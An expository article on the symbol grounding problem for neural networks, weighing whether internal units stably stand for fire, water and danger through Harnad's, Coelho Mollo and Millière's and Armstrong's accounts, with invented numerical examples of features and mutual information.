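# Symbol grounding in neural networks: whether internal units stably stand for things in the world

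## The problem and the three test cases: fire, water and danger

The symbol grounding problem, a question in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, asks what could make a system's internal symbols be about things in the world, apart from a person who interprets them that way. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, is the standard statement of it. Harnad had in mind the computer programs of the time, which rearranged explicit symbols according to explicit rules. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, compute with long lists of numbers instead. The problem still applies, because something would have to make some of those numbers stand for fire, water or danger.

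The problem contains two questions. The first is whether a network's internal states have a connection to the world that holds even when nobody is interpreting them. The second is whether people can rely on a fixed reading of those states. Suppose an engineer finds a number inside a network that goes up whenever there is a fire. Can the engineer still read it as "fire" next month, on unfamiliar inputs, after the network has had more training? A network might have a good connection to fire through numbers that shift too much for an outsider to follow. Conversely, anyone can rely on a fixed reading of the numerals in a desk calculator, but as Harnad (2003) pointed out in an encyclopedia entry also called *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, they have no more meaning to the calculator than numerals on a sheet of paper have to the paper.

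### The dictionary and the room

Harnad gives the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each word they look up is defined by more Chinese characters, which they must look up in turn, and Harnad calls this endless search a merry-go-round. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard but might be possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way by drawing on a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, because even correct definitions would never connect the characters to the things they stand for. He thinks a program that has only symbols is in the same position.

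The example comes from a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room, matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters by rules written in English, so well that people outside took him for a native speaker. He would still understand no Chinese. Since a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

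Harnad thought neural networks could help solve this problem. A network could learn from examples which features of an image reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and then produce the name "horse" when those features appear. The link from horse to name would be causal and wouldn't depend on an interpreter. Names could then be combined to describe new things. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one.

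But Harnad argued that a detector achieves little alone. He called a reliable response to horses "just an inert taxonomy". It does not yet mean "this is a horse", because it cannot combine with other names into statements. A typical finding in research on trained networks is that some internal number reliably goes up for some category. By Harnad's standard, this shows a name connected to a category, but not yet a meaningful statement.

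Modern language models learn mostly from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that replacing symbols with numbers does not in itself ground these models. The numbers in a text-trained model summarise which words tend to occur near which others, so they still relate words only to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière also found that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things, including links from words to other words, links from words to stored sensory impressions, and agreement between two speakers about what they are discussing. They consider *referential grounding* the central one. It is the link between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about. Theories of reference address what could establish such a link.

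### Grounding, understanding and consciousness

Searle's argument was about understanding, and Harnad's problem is narrower. In his 2003 entry, Harnad ties grounding to the capacity to pick out what one's symbols refer to. Words on a page lack this capacity, but a person who uses the name "Tony Blair" has it because the person's brain has some means of getting from the name to the man. Harnad doubted that this capacity is sufficient for meaning, because a robot might live among people for a lifetime, recognising, handling and naming everything they can, and have no felt experience. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a written dialogue with ChatGPT, he says the program lacks both sensory and bodily contact with what its words refer to and, separately, the feeling of understanding a sentence.

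The first half of that verdict has become outdated faster than the second. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models increasingly handle more than text and operate inside systems that use tools.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, separates an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in an artificial agent. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning. Müller thinks this involves conscious experience, since the experience of understanding is part of what people call understanding. Not everyone accepts this link between understanding and consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that one could hold that a program creates understanding without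 consciousness, or that a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness of a dog but not understand language.

Measurements of a network's internal numbers bear on Müller's easy problem. A household smoke alarm has a causal link to smoke and needs no interpreter to go off, but hardly anyone would say it understands fire, let alone feels anything about it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that critics of these models often combine such separate complaints under the broad charge that the models "lack understanding". Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, make no claim about whether the models understand.

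### How a picture or a sentence becomes numbers

A digital picture is already numbers, usually three for each dot, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Text needs a conversion. Software cuts it into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the network assigns each token a *vector*, an ordered list of numbers. From there on the network does arithmetic. Its basic element, the *neuron*, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice replaces negative totals with zero:

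output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Training sets the weights and constants without anyone assigning fire to a neuron. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

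Neurons are arranged in layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector that at any depth equals its starting vector plus the sum of what the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks). Models that take pictures as well as text can place both in one space of vectors. If training rewards a model for matching captions to pictures, a photograph of a campfire and the words "a campfire" end up with vectors that are close together.

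A small invented example shows what one might find inside. Take a layer with only three neurons, and three pictures.

| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | A + B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campfire | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Sunset | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Steaming kettle | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to the campfire and the sunset, perhaps because of the orange light. Neuron B responds to the campfire and the kettle, perhaps because something wispy is rising. Neuron C responds to the sunset and the kettle, for no obvious reason. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* because each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Reading any one of them as "fire" would be wrong for at least one of these pictures. Together, however, they can identify the campfire, since A plus B minus C is 8 for the campfire and 0 for everything else. A fixed weighted combination like this is called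 a *direction*. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

That direction was easy to find because the answer was already known. For a real network, researchers usually train a second model, most often a sparse autoencoder, on many recordings of the first network's activity. The second model learns to rebuild each recording from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. In the example, it might learn the entry (1, 1, 0) and rebuild the campfire's activity (4, 4, 0) as 4 times that entry, with every other entry at zero. The 4 is half of A + B − C. Such an entry is called an *extracted feature*. A person or another program then labels it "fire" after inspecting the inputs on which it is active.

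Most extracted features do not closely match any single neuron in the network. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports 2024 work on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared a random sample of extracted features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Manual inspection of some of the closest pairs found almost no resemblance in content.

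*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by "feature", from a single neuron to a node in a larger circuit, and attributes the variation to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. This report uses *unit* for any internal element, whether a neuron, direction or extracted feature, that someone proposes as representing a category. Barez and colleagues give a sensible standard for judging such a proposal. To count as a unit for blue, a neuron should have a high value where the word "blue" occurs and a value near zero elsewhere, and changing the value by hand should push the network's output towards or away from blue things.

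### Three categories that fail differently

Fire is an event that starts, spreads and goes out. More than one sense can detect it, through its light, flicker, heat and smoke. A camera gives a network plenty of evidence of fire, but the evidence is imperfect, because sunsets and orange lamps share some of these signs and a hydrogen flame is almost invisible in daylight.

Water is a substance defined by its composition, which photographs don't show. Gin, white vinegar and some acids look exactly like water in a glass, while water can also appear as ice, fog, surf or a damp patch on the ceiling. A unit that actually tracked "clear liquid" would do well on most holiday pictures but mistake gin for water.

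Dangerous things need not look alike. A cliff edge, a bowl of peanuts and a polite email asking for a password have nothing visible in common, and the peanuts endanger only someone with an allergy. The psychologist James Gibson called properties that depend on the animal in this way *affordances*, meaning what the environment offers an animal, and his chapter *The Theory of Affordances* counts water and fire among the things that offer something. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an apple, which still affords eating when the perceiver is not hungry, although its being edible depends in some sense on perceivers. Similarly, a cliff threatens a toddler whether or not the toddler fears it, but it does not threaten a gull. A unit for danger would therefore have to depend on both the hazard and the one at risk. Researchers who want to test such a unit must first decide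 whose danger they mean, which they don't have to do when collecting pictures of fire.

### The word, the picture and the thing

A unit that someone has labelled "fire" may track the word, the look of fire, or fire itself. The phrase "fire the manager" contains the word but involves no flames, while "the curtains caught and smoke filled the hall" describes a fire without using the word. A unit that responds to the first but not the second is tracking the spelling. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes in its title a feature that may do the same, since "coffee" and "coffins" share their first four letters but are unrelated in meaning.

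Pictures bring a network closer to the things they show, but less than they seem to. A live camera pointed at a burning shed and a recording of the same shed can deliver identical numbers. A network that receives only one frame will then compute identical values in every unit, so inspecting those values could not reveal which source it had. Any difference must lie in how the numbers were produced or in what happens next. For instance, a robot would detect more heat as it approached the shed, but not as it approached a screen showing it. Searle argued more broadly that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He also denied that a camera would help, because its signals would be just more uninterpreted symbols to the man in his Chinese room. Harnad disagrees about the camera and hopes to ground symbols through that kind of sensory contact.

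A model trained only on text is connected to fire only through what people have written about it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a person who writes about snow has brain states causally connected to snow itself, not just to descriptions of it, whereas any grounding a language model has is "human-delivered". One of the main disagreements among philosophers is whether a connection through other people's words can count as a real one.

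### Stability across situations, networks and time

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), on systems that combine neural networks with logical reasoning, describes the central challenge as keeping the link between internal concepts and real things both consistent and correct. A link can be consistent without being correct. For example, a unit that responds to every orange glow and nothing else is entirely consistent, but it is wrong as a unit for fire. Consistency can also mean several things.

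*Stability across situations* concerns a single network with fixed weights. The unit for fire should respond to a candle, a forest fire and a burning car, by day and by night, but not to a sunset. Barez and colleagues similarly define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify again in different contexts. Whether "bank" means a lender or a riverside may depend on the sentence, but the concept of a financial institution should remain much the same wherever it appears.

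*Stability across separately trained networks* concerns two networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights. The question is whether the second network contains a unit that behaves like the fire unit in the first. Neurons can't be matched by their position in the list, because position carries no information. In the small example above, swapping neurons A and C, along with all their connections, would leave the network's outputs exactly the same.

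*Stability across time* concerns one network at different moments: early and late in training, before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), or at the start and end of a long conversation. During a conversation, the weights normally stay fixed while the running vectors change with every token. A unit that stood for fire in March may respond to sirens by June. Philosophers can argue over whether the system remains grounded after such a change, but a fire alarm wired to that unit in March would be unreliable either way.

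One kind of stability does not guarantee the others. Two networks may each have an excellent fire unit but share no recognisable code, just as two people can both recognise fire without using corresponding brain cells. This difference would not undermine either network's connection with fire, but it would prevent an engineer from reusing one model's unit labels on the next.

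## Philosophical arguments about what makes a unit stand for something

A unit can keep standing for fire only if something made it stand for fire in the first place, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Harnad points to what a system can do with the things its symbols name, such as recognise and handle them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to how a system's internal states came to carry information about the world and why training kept them. The disagreement matters most for language models, which can describe a fire in detail without any direct contact with one.

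### Names for things a system can sense

Harnad starts from two human abilities: to *discriminate* things, by judging whether two of them are the same and how alike they are, and to *identify* them, by giving one name to a whole category. To discriminate, a system needs only an internal copy of the pattern each object produces on the senses, because it can superimpose one copy on another and register the mismatch. Copies alone don't allow identification, because there are endlessly many of them and the copies of horses blend into those of mules. Identification also requires the features that distinguish one category from another, and Harnad proposes that a neural network learns them. The network receives the copies along with feedback about the right names, and adjusts its weights until it stops confusing the categories.

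The features a network learns depend on what it has had to tell apart. A network that has only had to sort campfires from lakes can rely on the colour orange. If it must also tell campfires from sunsets, it will need something else, perhaps flicker or smoke.

Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, explains error with an imagined world of only mushrooms. One variety is nourishing, another is mildly poisonous, and they look almost the same. A forager who eats the wrong kind gets sick, and one who passes up the right kind goes hungry. These consequences train the forager's internal networks until they sort the mushrooms correctly. If the forager moves to new territory, the features the networks relied on may stop working, and they will have to find others. An error here is just eating the wrong thing or leaving the right one, and Harnad says that what the mushrooms "really"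 are is not at issue. The example fits danger, where the poison itself supplies the correction, better than it fits a network that sorts photographs. Nothing happens to that network when it mistakes a sunset for a fire, so people have to correct it by labelling the pictures.

Names can then combine, as in the earlier zebra example, and a combination can describe something that no network could learn from examples. Harnad imagines a "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. Nobody could collect pictures of one, but he considers its name as well grounded as "zebra", provided that "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in the description are grounded.

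Harnad wrote that "there are no concepts at the level of neural net activity alone," and he thought it a mistake to assign a meaning to a feature detector. In his view, a thought would involve the symbols, the sensory copies and the networks together. He also required the network's input to come from the senses. If the input is text, a match between it and the network's activity only relates one set of symbols to something else inside the machine. He did not equate grounding with meaning. He bet that a robot with the full range of human abilities would have a mind, but he said nobody could prove it.

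In 1990, Harnad expected neural networks to do the sensing and held that they lacked the means to combine names systematically. Language models combine names very well, but text-only models lack the sensing he expected networks to provide.

### Five kinds of grounding

The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in February 2026, almost three years after the first preprint. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding, which are applied below to the word "fire".

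| Kind of grounding | What it connects "fire" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual fires |
| Sensorimotor | Stored impressions of flames, heat and smoke |
| Relational | Other words, such as "burn" and "ash" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "fire" |
| Epistemic | Entries about fire in a store of facts |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves open how that second representation connects to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a small exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.

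Coelho Mollo and Millière direct the same argument at Harnad, whose solution they classify as sensorimotor. They ask what connects a stored impression of a horse to horses, if the impression is what gives "horse" its meaning. This is slightly hasty, because Harnad did answer that the connection is "purely causal", meaning that horses produce the impressions. But he also said that an impression no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, so he agrees that causation is not enough. To causation, Harnad adds the power to combine names and, eventually, a robot's full range of abilities, while Coelho Mollo and Millière add a history.

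### Smoke: information without error

Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition is that an internal state must carry information about something in the world. They give smoke as the standard example. Fire causes smoke, so the two tend to occur together, and smoke carries information about the presence of fire.

The philosopher Paul Grice used cases like this in 1957 to distinguish what he called natural meaning. In this sense, smoke means fire only if there is a fire, so smoke from a stage machine does not mean fire. But someone who sees that smoke and shouts "fire" has still said, falsely, that there is a fire.

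Fred Dretske later tried to build a theory of knowledge and belief on natural signs. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he proposed a very strict definition. A signal carries the information that there is a fire only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, a fire is certain:

P(fire | signal, background knowledge) = 1

Suppose a unit becomes active on 100 pictures, 90 of fires and 10 of sunsets. The probability of fire given the activity is 0.9. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the unit carries only the information that there is a fire or a sunset. If that is what the unit stands for, its response to a sunset is no longer a mistake. Anything else that activated the unit would also become part of what it stands for, so the unit could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Loosening the definition to allow a probability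 of 0.9 does not solve it, because the unit's activity still matches "fire or sunset" better than it matches "fire".

Carrying information is also not enough to make a unit stand for something, because every effect carries some information about its cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore require that the system use the information. For example, cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges, and later stages use those responses to find food and avoid walls. In a neural network, the readout would have to use the unit's value because of what the value indicates. This requirement still does not explain error, which their second condition is meant to address.

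### Danger: what the beaver's slap is for

The second condition is a history of selection. Theories known as *teleosemantics* explain what a state means by its function, and its function by its past. The function of hearts is to pump blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by doing so. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to representation. Evolution kept edge-detecting cells because they carried information about edges. When a drawing makes those cells respond where there is no edge, they misrepresent, because their function is to detect edges. Selection can also happen within one lifetime, when learning keeps some internal states and discards others.

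In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan gives the example of a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only when there is danger, and otherwise it interrupts their feeding. The habit therefore survived because of the occasions when a slap coincided with danger, so the slap means danger. Millikan adds that most slaps may well be false alarms, since beavers are skittish.

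This account differs greatly from Dretske's. If nine in ten slaps are false alarms, the probability of danger given a slap is only 0.1, but the slap still means danger. Missing one wolf is far worse for a beaver than making several unnecessary dives. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise argue that frequent errors in predator detection can be acceptable when the stakes are high enough. A test that counted how often a unit's activity coincided with danger might therefore reject a unit that does stand for danger. The example also shows that the slap means danger to the beavers that respond to it. For a unit in a network, one would have to look at what the readout does with the unit's value and who benefits.

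Selection does not determine exactly what a unit stands for. Philosophers have argued for decades about the frog, which snaps at both flies and small pellets. They disagree about whether evolution selected its detector for tracking flies or for tracking small dark moving things, which in the frog's pond were nearly always flies. A fire unit raises the same difficulty if every rewarded case in training was both a fire and an orange glow, because training could have selected it for tracking either. Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss such worries as misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. The ambiguity matters to engineers, though, because a unit that tracks orange glows will miss the blue flame of a gas leak. Harnad's account of learning implies a remedy, which is to include sunsets and gas flames in the training so that fires and orange glows don't always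 occur together.

The conditions are also easy to meet. In a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post, a reader asked how a language model differs in this respect from the controller of a heating system, which engineers also tune until it guides behaviour successfully. A smoke alarm seems to qualify too, since its makers chose the sensor because it signals smoke. Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably accept this, since they hold that simple systems can have states with meaning, and that an edge-detecting cell represents edges without knowing anything about them.

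### Water: two planets and a lucky network

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth. It is almost identical to Earth, but the clear liquid that people there drink and call "water" has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same thoughts and sensations about "water". Putnam argued that they were nevertheless talking about different substances, because each used the word for the liquid on their own planet.

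Two networks could start with the same weights and be trained on different planets, one on each, using only pictures and text that don't reveal the liquid's composition. Their training data would be identical, so their final weights would be too, and every unit in one would have an exact counterpart in the other. If Putnam is right about words, and if his argument extends to units, the two networks' water units would stand for different liquids, and inspecting the numbers in a network could not reveal which liquid its unit stands for.

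The accounts then disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose someone brings a glass of XYZ to Earth and the Earth network's water unit becomes active. Putnam would presumably count that as a mistake. Harnad's forager would not, since XYZ quenches thirst and makes nobody sick. Selection theories could go either way. The Earth network was trained on H₂O, but if what mattered to success was that the liquid was clear and drinkable, XYZ qualifies too. An engineer who monitors a drinking supply would care if the unit became active for gin, but not for XYZ. Text is more useful than pictures for telling gin from water, because written sources describe what gin contains and how distillers make it, which a photograph of a glass does not show.

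Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of making reference depend on a system's history. They imagine a language model whose randomly set weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. They call it Swamp LLM, after a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and produces a perfect duplicate of a person. Swamp LLM would give the same answers as the trained model, but in their view it would not be referentially grounded, because its states would have no causal connection to the world and no function. A short period of further training could start to change that.

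The historical condition separates grounding from reliability. An engineer's label for the trained model's fire unit would work equally well for Swamp LLM on the same inputs. Readers who find it absurd that two identical machines could differ in meaning have a reason to reject the condition. Keeping it means accepting that whether a unit is grounded depends on its past as well as its present behaviour.

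### How text alone might be enough

A model that learned only from text has no direct causal contact with fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that indirect contact is enough. People who write about fires have usually encountered some, and this shapes what they write. Even the order of words tends to follow the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". People rely on indirect contact too. Most have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium because a chain of testimony connects them to someone who has. On this view, a language model is another link in such a chain.

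The condition about selection is harder to meet. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore need to show that the model also has a function whose success depends on the world, and their main argument is that fine-tuning gives it one.

After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers purely by how truthful they are. If the question is how to put out burning cooking oil, these judges would rank "cover the pan" above "pour water on it," which can cause a fireball. Training then reinforces whatever internal states made the better answer more likely. If those states helped because they carried information about burning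 oil, then training selected them for carrying it, and carrying it becomes their function. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have grounded states, and its inventions count as errors by the standard of that function.

The philosopher Jumbo Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure. Models were already impressive before fine-tuning, Grindrod argued, so it would be odd if this step made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate matters, since simple organisms have meaningful internal states but unimpressive abilities. Fine-tuning may add little to what a model can do and still change what counts as success. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that grounding could depend on a few weeks of extra training.

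Their second, more tentative argument is that text prediction can be enough in some domains. There are vastly more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model needs far fewer parameters to track the situation and work out what people are likely to write about it than to memorise descriptions one by one, so training should favour internal states that track situations. Their best evidence comes from models trained on the moves of board games. They also suggest that a prompt can set a task whose success depends on the world, for instance by pairing a few colour names with amounts of red, green and blue.

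Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument from prediction to hold only in limited domains, because ordinary text lacks the fixed rules of games. Fiction creates a further difficulty, because training rewards a model as much for predicting the next word of a novel about a burning house as for predicting a news report of a real one. A unit that tracks whether *something in the text* is burning would work equally well for both, so prediction alone does not require the unit to distinguish real fires from invented ones.

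### Why a camera or a robot body may not help

If text can be enough for grounding, cameras and bodies are not necessary, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they are not sufficient either. Their example is CLIP, which learns to match photographs to captions. Real scenes caused the photographs, so CLIP has a causal connection to the world. But training rewards CLIP only for correct matches, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious pressure on it to track the world beyond what matching requires.

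This verdict seems inconsistent with their argument from prediction. There are far more possible photographs of campfires than kinds of campfire, so a network that has to match them all to captions should also do better by tracking fire than by memorising pictures. If efficiency can lead a text model to develop states that track the world, it is not clear why it couldn't do the same for CLIP.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a robot is more persuasive. SayCan, a system from 2022, uses a language model to break a spoken request into simple steps, which a robot then carries out. The robot's success or failure never changes the language model, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. RT-2, a later model, is different because it learned to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve goals in the physical world. Its training can keep internal states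 because they help the robot pick up the right object. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting systems have moved in this direction since they wrote the first version, and they name Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series.

Both accounts are compatible with having a body, but the results of action must shape the internal states. They do so for Harnad's mushroom forager, who would satisfy both accounts.

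### Is borrowed grounding enough?

Harnad replied to the first preprint within weeks, in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), on the blog Skywritings. He agreed that most words can be grounded indirectly, through other words. He estimated that a person who had directly grounded about 1,000 words could learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. But those 1,000 have to be learned by recognising and handling things. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, could learn from what sighted people told her because she had experience of her own to connect it to. Someone who understands "uranium" from a textbook has already experienced metal and heat. A text-only model has no such experience of anything, so the uranium example compares it with a person who lacks direct experience only of uranium.

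Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that dependence on other people explains how a state gets its meaning, but doesn't show that the state has no meaning of its own. In the 2026 post they concede that complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case. Part of the disagreement arises because Harnad asks what words mean *to* a system, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its states are about. An inherited connection could more plausibly fix what a state is about than make the state mean something to the system.

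*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, argues that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. The paper compares two routes from a question to a claim about the world. For a person in situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. Let P_AI(*h*) be the set that a human reader would take from the model's answer. The model's answer is sound when

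P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

so that everything in the answer is something the well-informed person could also have concluded. Anything outside P_human(*h*) is a hallucination. The human side of the diagram also has an arrow from people to the world, which represents experience, and the model's side has none. The model learns that people *say* Paris is the capital of France, and has no way to step outside the quotation marks and check. Whatever its states track, they track by exploiting content that people have already grounded.

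On this account, unlike the others, a statement is an error when reliable human sources don't support it. A hallucination can therefore be true, and a false statement is not a hallucination if reliable sources share the mistake. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, a state whose function is to track fire is wrong whenever it misses a fire, whatever the sources say.

The mathematics makes the thesis clear but does little to support it. The model's route has no arrow to the world because the diagram's designers left it out, and they also stipulated that a human interprets at the end. The argument is that a model that relies on people for its connection to the world has no connection of its own. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* extends this to models with cameras and to robots, on the grounds that they process digital representations and have no experience of the world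 itself. But human eyes also turn light into signals before the brain can use it. If the difference is conscious experience, the dispute is the one Müller called the hard problem, and no measurement of a unit will settle it. The paper acknowledges that philosophers still dispute whether richer contact between a machine and its surroundings could one day count as grounding.

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models, arguing that the theory owes its appeal to animals like the frog. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the frog itself is harmed by the error and the environment selects against such detectors. In preference tuning, a person compares an answer with their own beliefs and the model receives only a score, so on this view only the rater is connected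 to the world.

Raters who don't know what water does to burning oil may prefer an answer that recommends putting water on an oil fire. Training will then favour states that carry information about what raters believe over states that carry information about oil. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem in their example by assuming that the judges rank answers by truth. In practice, the argument from fine-tuning depends on the raters' knowledge, so it should work better for common facts about fire than for obscure ones.

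Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops firing when the fly is gone. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, but the weights don't change when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon change how they use "outside" and "fresh air" because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air.

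The Mars case shows that such a model can be dangerously out of date, and a danger unit built on its concept of "outside" would fail the settlers. It does not show that the model's states are about nothing, because a state can be wrong about what lies outside only if it is about what lies outside. People also think about things they can no longer be coupled to, such as Napoleon or the dinosaurs. Cojocariu could answer that those people are coupled to plenty of other things, but that is Harnad's argument again. The settlers could also tell the model where it is, which could immediately change its running vectors, and therefore its answers, without changing its weights.

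Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. This is a sensible warning about judging models by conversation. He also says that better tools for examining a network's internals would not help, because he thinks only living organisms with experience can achieve grounding. Anyone who doesn't share that premise can still ask what a unit carries information about and why training kept it.

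### Contents that may match no human word

In the 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a possibility they only hinted at in the paper, that any content in language models' internal states might not match human concepts. Training rewards a model for tasks that no animal ever had to do, and the model may track whatever features of the world help with those tasks. For example, a unit might stand for the sort of situation in which people write warnings. That would include many fires, some water and a good deal of danger, but would not match the concept of fire, water or danger.

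Such a unit could fully satisfy both conditions, and the label "fire" would still be wrong. Millikan could interpret the beaver's slap because everyone knows what beavers need. With a network, researchers have to find out what training rewarded, and there may be no short English phrase for it. A successful philosophical argument that language models are grounded would therefore not show that people can interpret them.

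Many systems now combine a language model with memory, search and other tools. In the post, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether content in such systems belongs to the model, to one module or to the whole loop. They also allow that artificial networks may need a different theory of content from the one philosophers developed for animals. They say any such theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states carry the content, and help predict what happens when someone changes those states.

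## Measuring how well a unit matches a category

Someone examining a particular unit can start by asking how well its activity predicts fires, a more modest question than what makes it stand for fire. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued for asking this kind of question. He thought people working on symbol grounding had concentrated on how symbols might be grounded in theory and neglected whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept.

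### Symbols relative to a set of environments

Armstrong counts a variable inside a system as a symbol for some feature of the world, within a stated set of environments, if knowing the variable lets one predict the feature well in those environments. He includes the environments because disputes about understanding tend to depend on them. One side describes a situation in which the symbol predicts the feature, and the other replies with one in which it doesn't.

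Someone who trains a network on pictures of black cats and white dogs may think they have built an animal classifier when they have built a colour classifier. Armstrong says that within the training pictures, the network's output is a symbol for "cat" and equally a symbol for "black", and that asking which one it really is makes sense only once there is a white cat or a black dog to test it on.

Armstrong's other example is a thermostat. In a laboratory, its internal variable matches both the temperature of the room and the current in the wire from its thermometer. If the thermometer is in direct sunlight, or someone connects a different wire, the variable still matches the current but no longer matches the room temperature. Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is better described as measuring current. A person who wanted the right temperature would move the thermometer into the shade,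 but a clever enough opponent could fool that person too. Armstrong expects every possible system, however intelligent, to fail in some environments, so on this view nothing is grounded in every environment.

Armstrong also advises checking that a category is well defined in an unusual environment before blaming a system for misapplying it there. Danger is often not well defined in such environments, because it depends on who is at risk.

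The criterion covers less than Armstrong suggests. He interprets Searle's denial that thermostats have beliefs as a complaint about poor correlation, but the man in Searle's Chinese room answers every question correctly without understanding any of them. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, the criterion measures whether a state carries information, but not whether the system uses that information or whether training selected the state to carry it.

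### One thousand scenes

Armstrong suggests mutual information or conditional entropy as the measure. *Entropy* is uncertainty expressed in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let F record whether a scene contains a fire, and let p be the proportion of scenes that do. Then

H(F) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Conditional entropy*, written H(F | U), is the average uncertainty about fire that remains once someone knows whether unit U is active. *Mutual information* is the uncertainty that this knowledge removes:

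I(U; F) = H(F) − H(F | U)

It is zero if the unit's activity says nothing about fire, and it equals H(F) if the activity settles the matter.

In an invented set of 1,000 scenes, 100 contain fires. The unit is active in 95 of the fire scenes and in 5 of the others. Before checking the unit, the uncertainty about whether a scene contains a fire is 0.47 bits. Of the 100 scenes where the unit is active, 95 contain fires, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Of the 900 where it is inactive, 5 contain fires, which leaves 0.05 bits. The weighted average is 0.07 bits, so the unit provides about 0.40 of a possible 0.47 bits of information about fire.

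Now suppose 300 of the 900 scenes without fire are sunsets, and the unit is active in 240 of these and in 5 of the other 600. It still responds to 95 of the 100 fires, but it is now active in 340 scenes in total. The remaining uncertainty rises to 0.33 bits, and the mutual information falls to about 0.14 bits. The unit and the fires could be the same in both cases, with only the other scenes changed.

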